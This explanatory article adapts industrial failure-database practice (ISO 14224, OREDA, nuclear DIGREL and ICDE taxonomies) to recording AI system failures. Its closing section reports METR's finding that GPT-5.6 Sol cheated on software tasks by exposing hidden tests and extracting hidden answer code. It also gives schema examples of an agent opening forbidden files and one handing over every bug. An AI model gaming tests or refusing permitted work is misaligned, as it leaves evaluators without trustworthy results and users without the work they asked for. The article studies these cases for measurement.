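# Recording AI system failures: failure modes, root causes and data-quality checks

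## What a failure record says and the words it uses

A failure record is a database entry that describes one failure in a fixed set of fields: which system failed and when, what people observed, the underlying cause, and what followed. The schema lists these fields and the values each can take. Oil and gas companies record failures of pumps, valves and compressors under ISO's *Petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries* (ISO 14224, 2016). Because the fields are the same, engineers can combine records from different plants. AI systems have no equivalent in general use. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared existing frameworks for AI incidents and found them inconsistent in what they collect and how they classify it, which makes incidents hard to compare.

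### A pump that leaks

A technician finds coolant on the floor under a water pump. She opens the pump and sees that the shaft seal has worn through. According to the maintenance log, nobody has inspected the pump for two years, although inspections were due every six months. By the time she has fitted a new seal, the plant has lost a day of production.

A good record keeps these facts in separate fields. The *failure mode* is the failure as people observe it on the failed system, whatever its cause. In the pump example, the mode is the leak. Tetra Pak's *Failure Modes*, part of a maintenance manual that restates the ISO categories, gives the example of an electric motor that does not turn. The *failure mechanism* is the physical or computational process that leads directly to the mode, here the wear of the seal. The *failure cause*, or root cause, is the circumstance in design, training,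 deployment, use or management that started the mechanism, here the missed inspections. The *consequence* is the lost day of production.

Failure modes and mechanisms do not correspond one to one, which is the main reason to record them separately. *Failures and failure analysis*, a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes a shutdown valve on a gas pipeline that fails to close on command. A broken spring, a blocked hydraulic line, friction at the stem or sand in the valve cavity can each cause that failure. Grouping these cases under one mode helps someone work out how often such valves stay open in an emergency, while separating them by mechanism helps someone order spare springs.

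Mechanism and cause are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, partly because the classification depends on whether one looks at the whole unit or at one of its parts. A worn seal is a mechanism when the pump has failed, but a workshop that tests seals on a bench would treat a leaking seal as the failure itself. Tetra Pak's *Failure Mechanisms* explains that the mechanism of the larger unit is, in practice, a failure mode of one of its parts. Whoever fills in the record therefore has to name the system first, then describe only that system's failure mode.

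A coding rule also has to set how far back to trace a cause, because the chain of causes has no natural end. NTNU recommends asking "why?" at least five times, and the first four answers in its example trace a pump failure to a bearing, then to missing lubrication, then to inadequate maintenance procedures, then to bad maintenance management. Tetra Pak's *Failure Causes* notes that people commonly do not know the causes in depth when they observe a failure. They can record the failure mode on the first day, but the cause may follow weeks later, after an investigation that many failures never get.

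### A chatbot that states a false refund rule

In an imaginary example, a customer asks an online shop's chatbot how long he has to return a pair of headphones. The chatbot answers sixty days, but the shop's limit is fourteen. The chatbot searches the shop's documents and passes the results to a language model, and the log shows that the search returned a policy page the shop had replaced in the spring. Nobody was responsible for removing old pages from the collection. The customer returns the headphones on day thirty and gets no refund. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites a real case of this type, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

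| Field | Leaking pump | Shop chatbot | What "hallucination" can mean here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Coolant leaks out | Chatbot states a false refund rule as fact | Output that is false but plausible |
| Failure mechanism | Wear of the shaft seal | Search returns an old page; model restates it as current | Generation of text without support |
| Failure cause | Missed inspections | No one had the job of removing old pages | "The model hallucinated", as a final explanation |
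| Consequence | A day of lost production | Customer loses his refund | A misled or wronged reader |

The comparison works well but is weaker in two places. A leak is visible on the floor, but a false refund rule looks exactly like a true one, so somebody has to check the answer against the policy before the failure can be recorded. ISO calls failures that are not immediately evident to staff *hidden failures*, and a large share of chatbot failures are probably of this kind. Automated monitoring helps only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

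ISO defines a failure as the loss of an ability to perform as required, which fits the pump because it worked and then stopped. The definition fits the chatbot less well, because nothing in it wore out and it may never have been able to answer this question correctly. That may be why a note in the standard excludes items that consist only of software. A broader definition works better for AI systems: a *failure* is an event or state in which a system does not perform a required function under its stated conditions of use. The other terms are easier to apply to AI systems. ISO already allows a mechanism to be logical as well as physical or chemical, and Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives a timeout that expires too early as an example of a software failure mode.

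### The trouble with "hallucination"

Many people would call the chatbot's answer a hallucination, and the word, used loosely, could go in any row of the table. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses it for a failure mode, meaning plausible but incorrect or fabricated content. Pan and colleagues list it beside brittleness, miscalibration and shortcut learning, which explain bad output rather than describe it, so there it means something closer to a mechanism. An investigator who enters "the model hallucinated" as the root cause has stopped the investigation one step too early. Cossio also counts ethical violations among the manifestations of hallucination, and whether an output is a violation depends at least partly on its consequences for people.

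Even as a plain description of output, "hallucination" has no stable meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example in which a language model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the source, but one who checks replies against the real world presumably would not. The shop's chatbot, by contrast, gave an answer that agreed with the page it was shown but contradicted the policy in force. The paper proposes stating in advance what counts as true, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when they conflict. A failure record can do the same and leave out the word "hallucination". For example, it can say that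 the answer "states a return period that differs from the policy in force on that date", which two people can check.

Loose wording can also lead to the wrong repair. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves "hallucination" for confident wrong answers and sorts them by asking the same question again in other words, or under other settings, without adding information. If any version brings out the right answer, the model had access to the fact but applied it inconsistently, and the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. If no version does, the fact is probably missing or out of reach, and the error is a confabulation. Existing repair methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which probably require outside knowledge or retraining.

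The researchers also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 11% concluded that a model needed external knowledge without testing whether rephrasing the question would have removed the error. The audit covered research papers, not failure records, and the rephrasing test is limited because a further rephrasing could always show that an apparent confabulation was a semantic illusion. Still, it seems sound to code the failure mode and leave the mechanism open, because nobody can tell from a single transcript which of the two errors occurred. Neither label would have helped in the shop's case, because the model had received the wrong page, an old one, and adding more documents would not have fixed that.

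### The parts of an AI system

Pan and colleagues stress that a deployed AI system is more than its model, so a record needs names for the other parts too. The *model* is the trained network that turns input into output. The *prompt* is the text the model receives, which usually combines the operator's standing instructions with the user's question. *Retrieval* is the search step that fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. *Tools* are programs that the model can call, for example to look up an order or pay a refund. *Memory* keeps information from earlier steps or conversations. *Permissions* set what the system may read, change or spend. *Human oversight* covers the people who check, approve or stop the system's actions, and the arrangements that let them do so.

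Several of these parts could have produced the same false sentence. The model might have generated "sixty days" without any page, the prompt might still have contained a Christmas extension, or a tool might have looked up the rule for another country. Permissions matter more for the consequences. If the chatbot had had authority to pay refunds, the shop would have lost money instead of the customer.

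An AI system can lead to a wrong action even when no component appears to have failed on its own. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. If that technician then fits the wrong seal to a pump, the assistant's failure is recorded as a cause in the pump's record.

### Failure, incident, near miss and hazard

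A system can fail without harming anyone, as when the chatbot gives the false rule to a customer who never returns anything. An *incident* is a harmful event, such as the loss of the refund, in which an AI system played or allegedly played a part. Some definitions also include near misses. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, the customer might mention the sixty days to an employee on day ten and hear the correct rule in time. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, even if nothing has happened yet. The old policy page became a hazard the day the shop replaced it.

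Incidents can also occur without any failure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition Sidhu and colleagues quote, counts harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system as an incident. A swindler who uses a language model to write persuasive letters may cause an incident even though the model works as its developer specified. Databases of failures and incidents therefore overlap, but each includes cases that the other doesn't.

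Engineers use *fault* and *error* more strictly than people do in everyday speech. ISO defines a fault as the state of being unable to perform as required, and a failure as the event that brings about that state. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or observed value and the correct one. If an employee reads every answer before it goes out and deletes the sixty days, there was an error inside the system but the system did not fail, provided that the employee counts as part of it. Whether an event is a failure depends just as much on the system's stated function. If a system finds its reasoning unsupported and refers the question to a person, Pan and colleagues would count that as a success. A shop that had promised its customers instant answers at night might count the same event as a failure.

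### Free text and codes

People describe failures in their own words. One technician writes "pump leaking", another "seal gone", a third "coolant on floor". A search for "leak" finds only the first of these, and may also return "checked for leaks, none found". Reports about the chatbot would vary in the same way, with entries such as "made up policy", "wrong refund info" and "hallucinated". Sexton, Brundage and colleagues, who study maintenance work orders, describe text that can be rich in context but that analysts cannot use directly, because it contains misspellings, abbreviations and jargon, some of it peculiar to one workforce. Codes, which are labels from a fixed list of categories (a *taxonomy*), make the entries easy to count, because all three technicians choose "external leakage".

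Codes can also be wrong, and their errors are harder to see. Slides on maintenance data, hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduce a work order stating that a water pump has failed and leaked all its coolant, but the field that should mark a breakdown contains FALSE. Orders for a failed level sensor and a failed compressor seal have the same value. A count based on that field would find no breakdowns among the three, and the mistake is visible only in the text. According to the slides, analysts could not calculate the average time between failures until software had processed the written descriptions.

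Even a correct code such as "false statement" leaves out the sixty days, the page they came from, the order of events and any doubts the coder had. A fixed list also leads coders to put an unfamiliar failure in the nearest category. It makes sense to keep the codes for counting, and the original text and logs for checking the codes or recoding the event when the list changes. Sidhu and colleagues treat the balance between structured fields and open text as an unsolved problem. It may have no general solution, because the right balance depends on who will use the records.

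### Who uses the records

Developers use a record to repair a system. The shop's engineers need the exact question and answer, the page the search returned, the prompt and the model version. Without these, they may be unable to reproduce the failure. They care most about the mechanism because it determines whether they delete a page or change the model.

A single transcript has little value to researchers looking for patterns. They need many organisations to apply the same codes in the same way so that they can see, for instance, whether systems without a certain safeguard appear more often in harmful events. They also need the *exposure*, the amount of use during which failures could have occurred, because a hundred false answers in a thousand conversations is a much higher rate than a hundred in a million.

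Authorities have to decide whether to act, often early. They need to know which product failed, whom it harmed and how badly, and whether the harm continues, but they can wait for a full causal analysis. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template at first covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report.

No single form serves all of these people equally well, and Sidhu and colleagues attribute some of the variation between reporting frameworks to a lack of agreement on what reports are for. Reporters will guess if a form requires root causes on the first day, but developers won't know what to repair if it covers only the product and the harm. Sidhu and colleagues propose an initial report in which reporters provide what they reasonably can and mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, with the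 rest added in follow-up reports. On the day of the complaint, the shop could enter the false answer as known and the number of customers who had received it as an estimate. It would mark the mechanism as unknown until somebody had read the log.

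## How oil, gas and nuclear databases record failures

Oil companies pooled failure records for almost two decades before ISO published a standard for such data. A single offshore platform may have only two or three large compressors, too few to show how often such machines fail, so in 1981 a group of companies began to collect failure records in one format. The project, called OREDA (short for "offshore reliability data"), issued its first handbook in 1984 and in 1993 promoted its format as the basis for an international standard. ISO published the first edition of that standard, ISO 14224, in 1999. Many of the national delegates who worked on it also represented their companies in OREDA, so they drew on their experience with the database. ISO last reviewed the standard in 2022 and confirmed the third edition, from 2016, as the current text.

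### Three linked records

ISO 14224 requires data on equipment, failures and maintenance, and OREDA keeps a separate type of record for each. Eisinger and Clavé (2018) describe the structure in *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA®) collection*. An equipment record, which they call inventory data, identifies a machine and gives its class, its specification and how its owner operates it. A failure record describes one failure and links to the machine that failed. A maintenance record gives the date of one job, the work done, the people and parts it took, and how long it lasted. If the job was a repair, its record links to the failure that made it necessary. Routine servicing doesn't follow a failure, so its record links directly to the machine.

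Storing equipment details separately from failures means nobody has to re-enter a pump's make and size each time it breaks down. More importantly, every machine in the programme has an equipment record, including those that never fail, so the number of failures can be compared with the number of machines that could have failed. AI incident databases generally have no equivalent list of systems, because they add a record only when something goes wrong.

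ISO also limits the data to equipment in operation, excluding results from laboratory tests and manufacturing. Under the same rule, a chatbot's failure records would leave out its benchmark scores.

### Levels and boundaries

A database must assign each failure to a specific piece of equipment. The standard arranges equipment in nine levels: industry, business category, installation, plant, section or system, equipment unit, subunit, maintainable item and part. The upper five describe a machine's location and use, and the lower four describe the machine itself and its components. In an example from Eisinger and Clavé, a compressor is an equipment unit with separate subunits for compressing the gas, transmitting power and controlling the machine. The casing and the shaft seals are maintainable items, which means a technician can repair or replace them individually.

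Most coding happens at two of these levels. The failure mode and severity normally describe the equipment unit, while the mechanism normally describes a subunit or maintainable item inside it. A coder therefore has to know exactly where the unit ends, and Eisinger and Clavé show boundary drawings for a compressor, a gas turbine and a control system. If the boundary around a pump excludes its electric motor and a motor winding burns out, the coder records the failure against the motor and not the pump, even though the pump has stopped moving liquid. If the boundary includes the motor, the same event counts as a pump failure. Either boundary can work, but two companies that choose different ones cannot compare their pumps' failure records.

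### Failure modes by class, mechanisms for everything

ISO prescribes a separate list of failure modes for each class of equipment, but a single list of mechanisms and a single list of causes for all classes. *ISO 14224* (Selvik and Isaksen, 2016), a talk by the standard's technical editor and a safety consultant, mentions this as a feature of the terminology. This is probably because a failure mode describes what has happened to a function, and functions differ between machines. A valve can fail to close on demand and a winch can let its wire slip, but neither can happen to a pump. A mechanism is a process in a material or a circuit, and steel corrodes in a valve much as it does in a pump. Causes also recur across machines, since a maintenance crew can skip inspections on any type of equipment.

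Short lists of failure modes for each equipment class also make coding quicker. Tetra Pak merges the failure modes of many classes into one table with 48 entries, so someone coding a pump failure has to read past entries such as loss of buoyancy and faulty output frequency. A shared list is useful for mechanisms, though, because it lets an engineer add up everything that corrosion has damaged in a plant, whatever the machine.

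The gain depends on everybody using the same codes. Limble, which sells maintenance software, uses the code SPS for an unexpected shutdown in its sample list for a utility pump. Tetra Pak's table uses UST. Data merged from users of the two lists would have one failure mode under two codes. ISO seems to have anticipated this. According to the standard's table of contents, the annex on notation for failure and maintenance data is normative, meaning that users must follow it. The annex on the attributes of each equipment class is informative, so a company has some freedom in how it describes a pump, but much less in how it codes the pump's failure.

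### Critical, degraded and incipient failures

The same failure mode can be serious in one case and trivial in another, so severity has a field of its own. Selvik and Isaksen give the standard's three classes:

- A *critical failure* immediately ends the unit's ability to perform a required function. For example, the shaft of a pump seizes.
- A *degraded failure* leaves the fundamental function in place but compromises one or more functions. The pump still delivers liquid, but at too low a pressure.
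- An *incipient failure* is an imperfection that might develop into a degraded or critical failure if nobody corrects it. The pump delivers everything it should, but it has begun to vibrate.

These classes record severity, which Eisinger and Clavé define as a failure's effect on the equipment unit, regardless of the configuration outside the unit's boundary. A pump that seizes has a critical failure even if a standby pump takes over within seconds and the plant loses nothing. This definition lets analysts compare pumps between plants with and without standby units. It also gives "critical" a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech, where the word suggests danger to people. Harm and lost production belong in the fields for consequences.

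### One pump failure in codes

The leaking pump with the worn shaft seal shows how the fields are used together. In this example, the pump circulates coolant through the plant and was still running when the technician found the puddle.

| Record | Field | Entry | Tempting but wrong, or doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Class and service | Pump, circulates coolant | |
| Failure | Failure mode | ELP, external leakage of process medium | ELU, external leakage of utility medium |
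| Failure | Severity | Degraded | Critical |
| Failure | Maintainable item | Shaft seal | |
| Failure | Mechanism | Wear | Leakage |
| Failure | Cause | Maintenance error | Expected wear and tear |
| Maintenance | Activity and duration | New seal, one day | |

The process medium is the liquid the pump is meant to move, and a utility medium, such as lubricating oil, helps the pump run. Limble's list gives coolant as an example of a utility fluid, so a coder who matched words would choose ELU. Coolant is this pump's process medium, so the right code is ELP, but the coder can see that only from the equipment record.

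The failure is classed as degraded because the pump still moved coolant but leaked some of it. The lost day of production does not make the failure critical, because that loss was a consequence for the plant.

"Leakage" also appears in the list of mechanisms. Tetra Pak repeats ISO's instruction that, when the failure mode is already leakage, the coder should choose a mechanism closer to the cause wherever possible. Otherwise the coder would record the pump's leak twice without recording why it leaked.

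The cause is the hardest field to fill in. ISO's "expected wear and tear", which covers wear from normal operation, could fit this seal. "Maintenance error" could also fit, because nobody had inspected the seal for two years and Tetra Pak describes such an error as a mistake, negligence or oversight during maintenance. "Management error", which covers planning and organisation, would fit better if the planners had never scheduled the inspections. Because the maintenance log may not show which applies, each group of causes has a general entry for cases where no further details are known, as does each group of mechanisms. A coder who knows only that the problem lay somewhere in operation or maintenance can record that without guessing the specific cause.

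### What OREDA counts, and what gets lost

OREDA's definition of a failure covers more than breakdowns. Eisinger and Clavé include partial failures that take a machine out of service for repair, defects that inspectors find and that need repair, and failures of safety and monitoring devices. They exclude planned maintenance and shutdowns with an external cause. A shutdown counts only if somebody recorded maintenance work because of it. This keeps false alarms out of the data, but a machine that stops, restarts and runs normally leaves no failure record. The same rule would exclude a large share of chatbot failures, since a user who gets a bad answer often just asks again and nobody repairs anything.

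People interpret the facts about a failure several times between the event and the analysis. Selvik and Isaksen describe a sequence in which staff on site observe an event and enter it in the company's own information system. A data collector then translates the entry into the fields of the reliability database, and an analyst interprets it again. One lesson Selvik and Isaksen draw from experience, 17 years after the first edition of the standard, is that data on mechanisms and causes need to improve. They also want operating and maintenance staff to see more of the benefit, presumably because those staff do much of the recording and other people use the results. ISO's clause on data quality calls for completeness and accuracy, but it doesn't give technicians a reason to fill in the form.

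Each OREDA member company checks its own records before submitting them, and the project manager checks them more thoroughly before they enter an anonymised database. OREDA collects data in phases of about three years, and the members decide at the start of each phase which equipment to cover.

### From handbook to online access

For three decades, outsiders saw OREDA's data mainly in printed handbooks. The sixth edition, from 2015, covered 25 equipment classes in two volumes, one for equipment above the water and one for subsea equipment. Its tables listed failure rates and repair times, and cross-tabulated failure modes against failure mechanisms and against maintainable items. Readers could not produce other combinations from the printed tables.

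The sixth edition of the handbook is the latest public one. According to OREDA's *Standards & publications*, OREDA@Cloud, an online service, has replaced the handbook and offers new and expanded data that users can search and filter. The service dates from the project's 2018–2020 phase, and members' fees and outside subscriptions fund it. In the current phase (2024–2026), the project has become a not-for-profit company registered in the United Kingdom and has begun to cover lower-carbon equipment.

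Selvik and Isaksen describe a typical choice between a few records from machines that match one's own exactly and many pooled records from machines that are only similar. Eisinger and Clavé acknowledge that specific data will often be better than OREDA's, but that such data rarely exist. Someone who wants to know how often a particular AI model fails at a particular task will probably face the same choice.

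### When the equipment is a computer

ISO's list of failure mechanisms has one entry for software. It covers faulty or missing control, monitoring or operation "due to software failure", with no further detail about what went wrong in the program. This is probably enough for a compressor with a small controller, but of little use to someone studying the controller itself.

A reactor protection system shuts down the reactor or starts emergency cooling when measurements leave the safe range. To judge whether a plant is safe enough, engineers use probabilistic risk analysis, which starts from a list of the ways each part can fail and estimates how likely combinations of failures are to damage the reactor core. When digital equipment began to replace analogue circuits in protection systems, engineers needed a list that covered it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Failure Modes Taxonomy for Reliability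 Assessment of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2015) provides one, drawn up by an international task group called DIGREL.

The group began by collecting the lists of failure modes that 12 organisations already used. It called entries that described the effect on a function, such as "failure to actuate", functional failure modes, and entries that named the defect, such as "frozen sensor", structural failure modes. The software entries had little detail, and six of the 18 software lists only identified software as a possible source of common-cause failure.

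DIGREL gave priority to function, partly because a risk analyst has to know whether the reactor will shut down when it should. A description such as "frozen sensor" does not answer that until somebody has traced the effect through the rest of the system. The group also concluded that nobody could list every failure mode at every level, but that a short list of effects could cover them all. For example, the same program may run on several computers, and the same triggering condition may drive one module's output too high and another's too low. Functional descriptions do not tell a repairer what to fix, so the group expected analysts to combine both kinds of description.

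### Five levels and four questions

The taxonomy divides a protection system into five levels. The top level is the complete *system*, which consists of *divisions* (four in the group's example) that are physically and electrically separate and back each other up. A division contains *units* that acquire and process measurements, vote, or pass on data. A unit contains *modules*, such as a circuit board, an operating system or an application program. *Basic components*, such as memory chips, are at the bottom. The failure effect at one level becomes the failure mode at the level above. The top three levels make no significant distinction between hardware and software, because a division that fails to order a shutdown has failed in the same way whatever went wrong inside it. The taxonomy distinguishes them at the module level, which is also the lowest level for software because the experts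 had no agreed way to divide programs into basic components.

The model has four elements for each failure. The *fault location* is where the failure starts, and the *failure mode* is how it appears there. The *uncovering situation* is how people or machines notice the failure, and the *failure effect* is how it changes the output and so affects other parts. In practice, the group classified effects and left analysts to identify failure modes at the lower levels case by case.

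The effects fall into four classes, which suit a chatbot surprisingly well:

| Failure effect | Unit in a protection system | The shop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, ordered | Stops, with outputs at preset values | Goes offline and shows a prepared message |
| Fatal, haphazard | Stops, with outputs in an unpredictable state | Breaks off in the middle of a refund |
| Non-fatal, implausible | Keeps running, with obviously wrong results | Replies with a jumble of characters |
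| Non-fatal, plausible | Keeps running, with wrong results that look right | States a return period of sixty days |

"Fatal" only means that the unit stops working. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that non-fatal failures may have worse consequences, because they are harder to detect. A crash is relatively harmless if a watchdog circuit detects it and the system goes to a safe state.

An example from the report shows why. A converter turns the voltage from a sensor into a 16-bit number. If all 16 bits stick at zero, the software detects this and puts the module into a predefined state. If individual bits change at random, the number is wrong but may still be valid, and the group cautiously assumes that the software doesn't detect the error. The module then sends on the wrong value. The error is stopped only at the next stage, where processing units compare the signals from the four divisions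 and accept a value on which three agree.

There are four uncovering situations. Continuous monitoring may detect the failure, a periodic test may find it later, or it may trigger an unneeded action, such as a reactor shutdown during normal operation. In the worst case, it stays hidden until the system has to act and cannot. The field also matters for the statistics, because a fault that monitoring finds in a second leaves the plant exposed for far less time than one that stays hidden for a year until a test. The group noted that the share of failures that tests detect can change the estimated probability of failure by a factor of ten or more, and that this share is often little more than the designer's judgement.

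The old refund page in the shop's collection was discovered only through a real demand. A periodic test with questions about current rules might have found it first, but not if the testers worked from the same wrong document. DIGREL similarly notes that periodic tests cannot detect errors in specifications, because the system does what the specification says. It also treats the specification as a possible fault location, separate from hardware and software. An AI schema could include instructions as a fault location in the same way, to cover those that were wrong from the start.

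### Did the taxonomy meet its own requirements?

The group wrote down nine requirements before it built the taxonomy and judged the result against them afterwards.

| Requirement | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous definitions | Met | Location, effect and uncovering situation all have clear definitions |
| Complete set | Met | Any failure that one can postulate has a place |
| Hierarchical order | Met | Broad classes divide into narrower ones |
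| Mutually exclusive classes | Met | Values within a field do not overlap |
| Data available now or later | Open | Few existing data fit the taxonomy |
| Similar modes for similar components | Met | All components use the same fields |
| Enough detail to show dependencies | Open | Modelling dependencies was outside the project |
| Usable in risk analysis | Open | Some different behaviours fall into one class |
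| Captures defences against spreading faults | Not met | Covers detection, but not isolation or correction |

The group was candid in publishing the last four results, which fell short, but some of the favourable verdicts deserve less weight. Completeness was fairly easy to achieve because every failure is either fatal or non-fatal, and so has a place in the taxonomy. Such broad classes also explain part of the trouble with usability. An action that comes too early and one that comes too late can lead to different accidents, yet the taxonomy may not distinguish them. A bit stuck at one and a bit stuck at zero can also end up in the same class despite having different effects. The group had recognised in advance that completeness and practicality conflict.

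The first verdict is also based on the wording of the definitions. Clear wording helps, but it does not show that two analysts would choose the same code for the same failure. A designer of an AI schema would need to test this by having several people code the same cases.

The lack of data may be the most familiar problem to people who work with AI. Electronic products are sold only briefly, so a new generation often arrives before engineers have much experience with the old one. The group considered data from the previous generation acceptable if the technology was the same or similar. Manufacturers seldom tested products under operating conditions and were sometimes reluctant to share experience. Operators' reports were the best source, but they often lacked a realistic analysis of the root cause, partly because a failure may appear far from where it began.

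### Shared causes and what links the failed units

The vote between four divisions works well if only one is wrong. If all four run the same defective program, they may all make the same mistake, and the vote will confirm it. The group distinguishes this *common-cause failure*, in which one fault exists in several places, from a *cascade*, in which one part's wrong output becomes another part's wrong input. The shop's chatbot failure was a cascade, because the search returned an old page and the model repeated it. If three chatbots gave the old rule because they used the same collection of pages, that would be a common-cause failure.

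ISO's list of mechanisms includes common-cause failures of instruments, but a single code cannot show which units failed together or why. Nuclear databases have a special record for these details. Engineers in the United States follow the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, and the international ICDE project uses the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE General Coding Guidelines* (2004). ICDE began with six kinds of component, including pumps, emergency diesel generators and batteries.

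The key idea is to separate the cause of a failure from its *coupling factor*. The cause explains why a component failed, and the coupling factor explains why other components failed in the same way. Causes include design errors, faulty manufacture, poor maintenance and heat. Coupling factors include a shared design, installer, maintenance routine or location.

For example, one crew might skip the inspections on all four of the plant's identical coolant pumps. Two pumps leak, the third has a worn seal that still holds, and the fourth is in good order. The cause is poor maintenance, and the coupling factor is that one crew looks after all four pumps on one schedule. Doing the inspections removes the cause. Recording the coupling factor as well points to a second remedy, which is to give two of the pumps to another crew so that the next lapse, whatever it is, affects fewer pumps.

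ICDE would treat the four pumps as one event, which it defines as the impairment of two or more components over a relevant period as the direct result of a shared cause. The coder first identifies the *exposed population*, meaning all the similar components that the cause could affect in that event, including those that escaped damage. The coder then grades each one as completely failed, degraded, incipient or working. The coolant pumps would be entered as two degraded, one incipient and one working. This list of grades, called the impairment vector, records near misses as well as failures. Here it would show that three of the four pumps were on the way to failing, which is a more serious problem for the plant than one leaking pump would suggest.

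The failures can happen at different times within ICDE's relevant period, which is two inspection intervals, or a scheduled outage period if the interval is unknown. With inspections every six months, a leak in March and another in October could belong to one event. The long period suits hidden faults, because two pumps can be defective together for months before anyone notices either. It can still be unclear whether two failures share a cause, so the event record has separate fields for the strength of the shared cause, the timing and the coder's justification.

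Another ICDE record holds the statistics for a wider group of similar components, including the length of observation, the number of demands and the number of independent failures. These figures help show how frequent the shared failures are. That can matter a great deal, since DIGREL describes common-cause parameters as by far the most influential type of data in its models.

### Design rules for AI failure records

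An AI schema can adopt the link between equipment and failure records almost unchanged, provided that the equipment record has dates and versions. A pump usually remains much the same for years, but a chatbot may change overnight when a supplier updates the model or an employee edits the prompt. The failure record should therefore point to the configuration in use at the time, including the model version, prompt, document collection and tools, and not just the product name. The operator should also open an equipment record for each system when it goes into service, so that the data include systems with no recorded failures.

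The list of failure modes should depend on what the system is for. A list for customer-service chatbots might include misstating a policy and refusing to answer a permitted question. A list for coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, might include changing a file outside the task. Both kinds of system can share a list of causes, and much of ISO's list already fits. For example, an old page that nobody removed looks like a maintenance error, or a management error if nobody was responsible for removing it.

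Failure mechanisms transfer less well to AI systems. A technician can inspect a worn seal, but an engineer usually has to infer why a language model produced a particular sentence. A long list of supposed mechanisms would encourage people to guess, so it seems better to start with a few broad groups, such as retrieval, model, tools and permissions, each with a general entry for cases where nobody knows the specific mechanism.

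An AI failure record should have one field for DIGREL's distinction between plausible and implausible errors and another for how the failure was detected. With both fields, an analyst could see, for example, that customers had found nearly all of a chatbot's plausible errors and that its monitoring had found none. The severity field should describe how much of its function the system lost, and harm should be recorded in the consequence fields.

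OREDA requires recorded maintenance work, but an AI failure database should not, because a retry can hide an AI failure without repairing it. A schema can count the failed attempt and record separately whether a retry succeeded. It should also have a field for the coupling factor, with values such as a shared model, prompt template, document collection or supplier. If a model update makes two hundred shops' chatbots misstate refund rules, two hundred separate records will adequately describe the wrong answers, but the supplier will need the coupling field to see that they are related.

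## Deciding what counts as one failure, and of which system

The two hundred shops whose chatbots gave wrong refund rules count as one failure if the unit is the faulty model update, as several thousand if it is the wrong answer, and as none if no shop claimed that its chatbot would know the rules. A schema's designers must settle these questions in writing before anyone codes an event, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever rule gives the better number.

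### What the system is supposed to do

A system can only fail at something it was supposed to do, so its equipment record should state its required function and its *operating envelope*, meaning the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the operator claims the system works. Pan and colleagues also include how far the context may drift and what hostile conditions to expect. For the shop's chatbot, the entry might read: "The chatbot answers customers' questions about orders and returns, in English, according to the policy in force that day. It does not reveal other customers' data."

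An operator can improve its figures by narrowing the envelope. For example, if a shop's envelope excludes customers who try to trick the chatbot, the shop won't record a failure when they succeed. But customers don't know where the envelope ends, so they will ask questions outside it. It seems safer to record failures outside the envelope too and mark them, so that an analyst can include or exclude them when counting.

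The required function also covers how the system reaches its result. Pan and colleagues want failure definitions to include unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions and unsafe tool use, as well as incorrect outcomes. Under that definition, an agent that reaches the right answer through an unacceptable process has failed.

The choice can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, that a model completes half the time. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

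METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task disallows, instead of solving the task within its limits. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of set-up.

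| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

All three figures describe the same attempts by the same model, and METR considers none of them robust. Transformer notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A ranking based on the 270-hour figure would mean little, because METR does not trust its tasks to measure horizons that long. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, although METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

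Leaving out the disputed attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. Disputed events in a failure database are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Counting disputed attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that copies an answer might also have been able to work it out, though the attempt is still good evidence about its conduct. METR judged the model's ability from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

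A schema can keep both kinds of evidence by recording result and conduct in separate fields, then stating which combinations count as failures:

| What a coding agent does | Result | Conduct | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug as instructed | Correct | Permitted | No |
| Copies the fix from a file it may not open | Correct | Forbidden | Yes |
| Cannot find the bug and hands over to a person | None | Permitted | No, if the task allows a handover |
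| Hands over every bug, however simple | None | Permitted | Yes |

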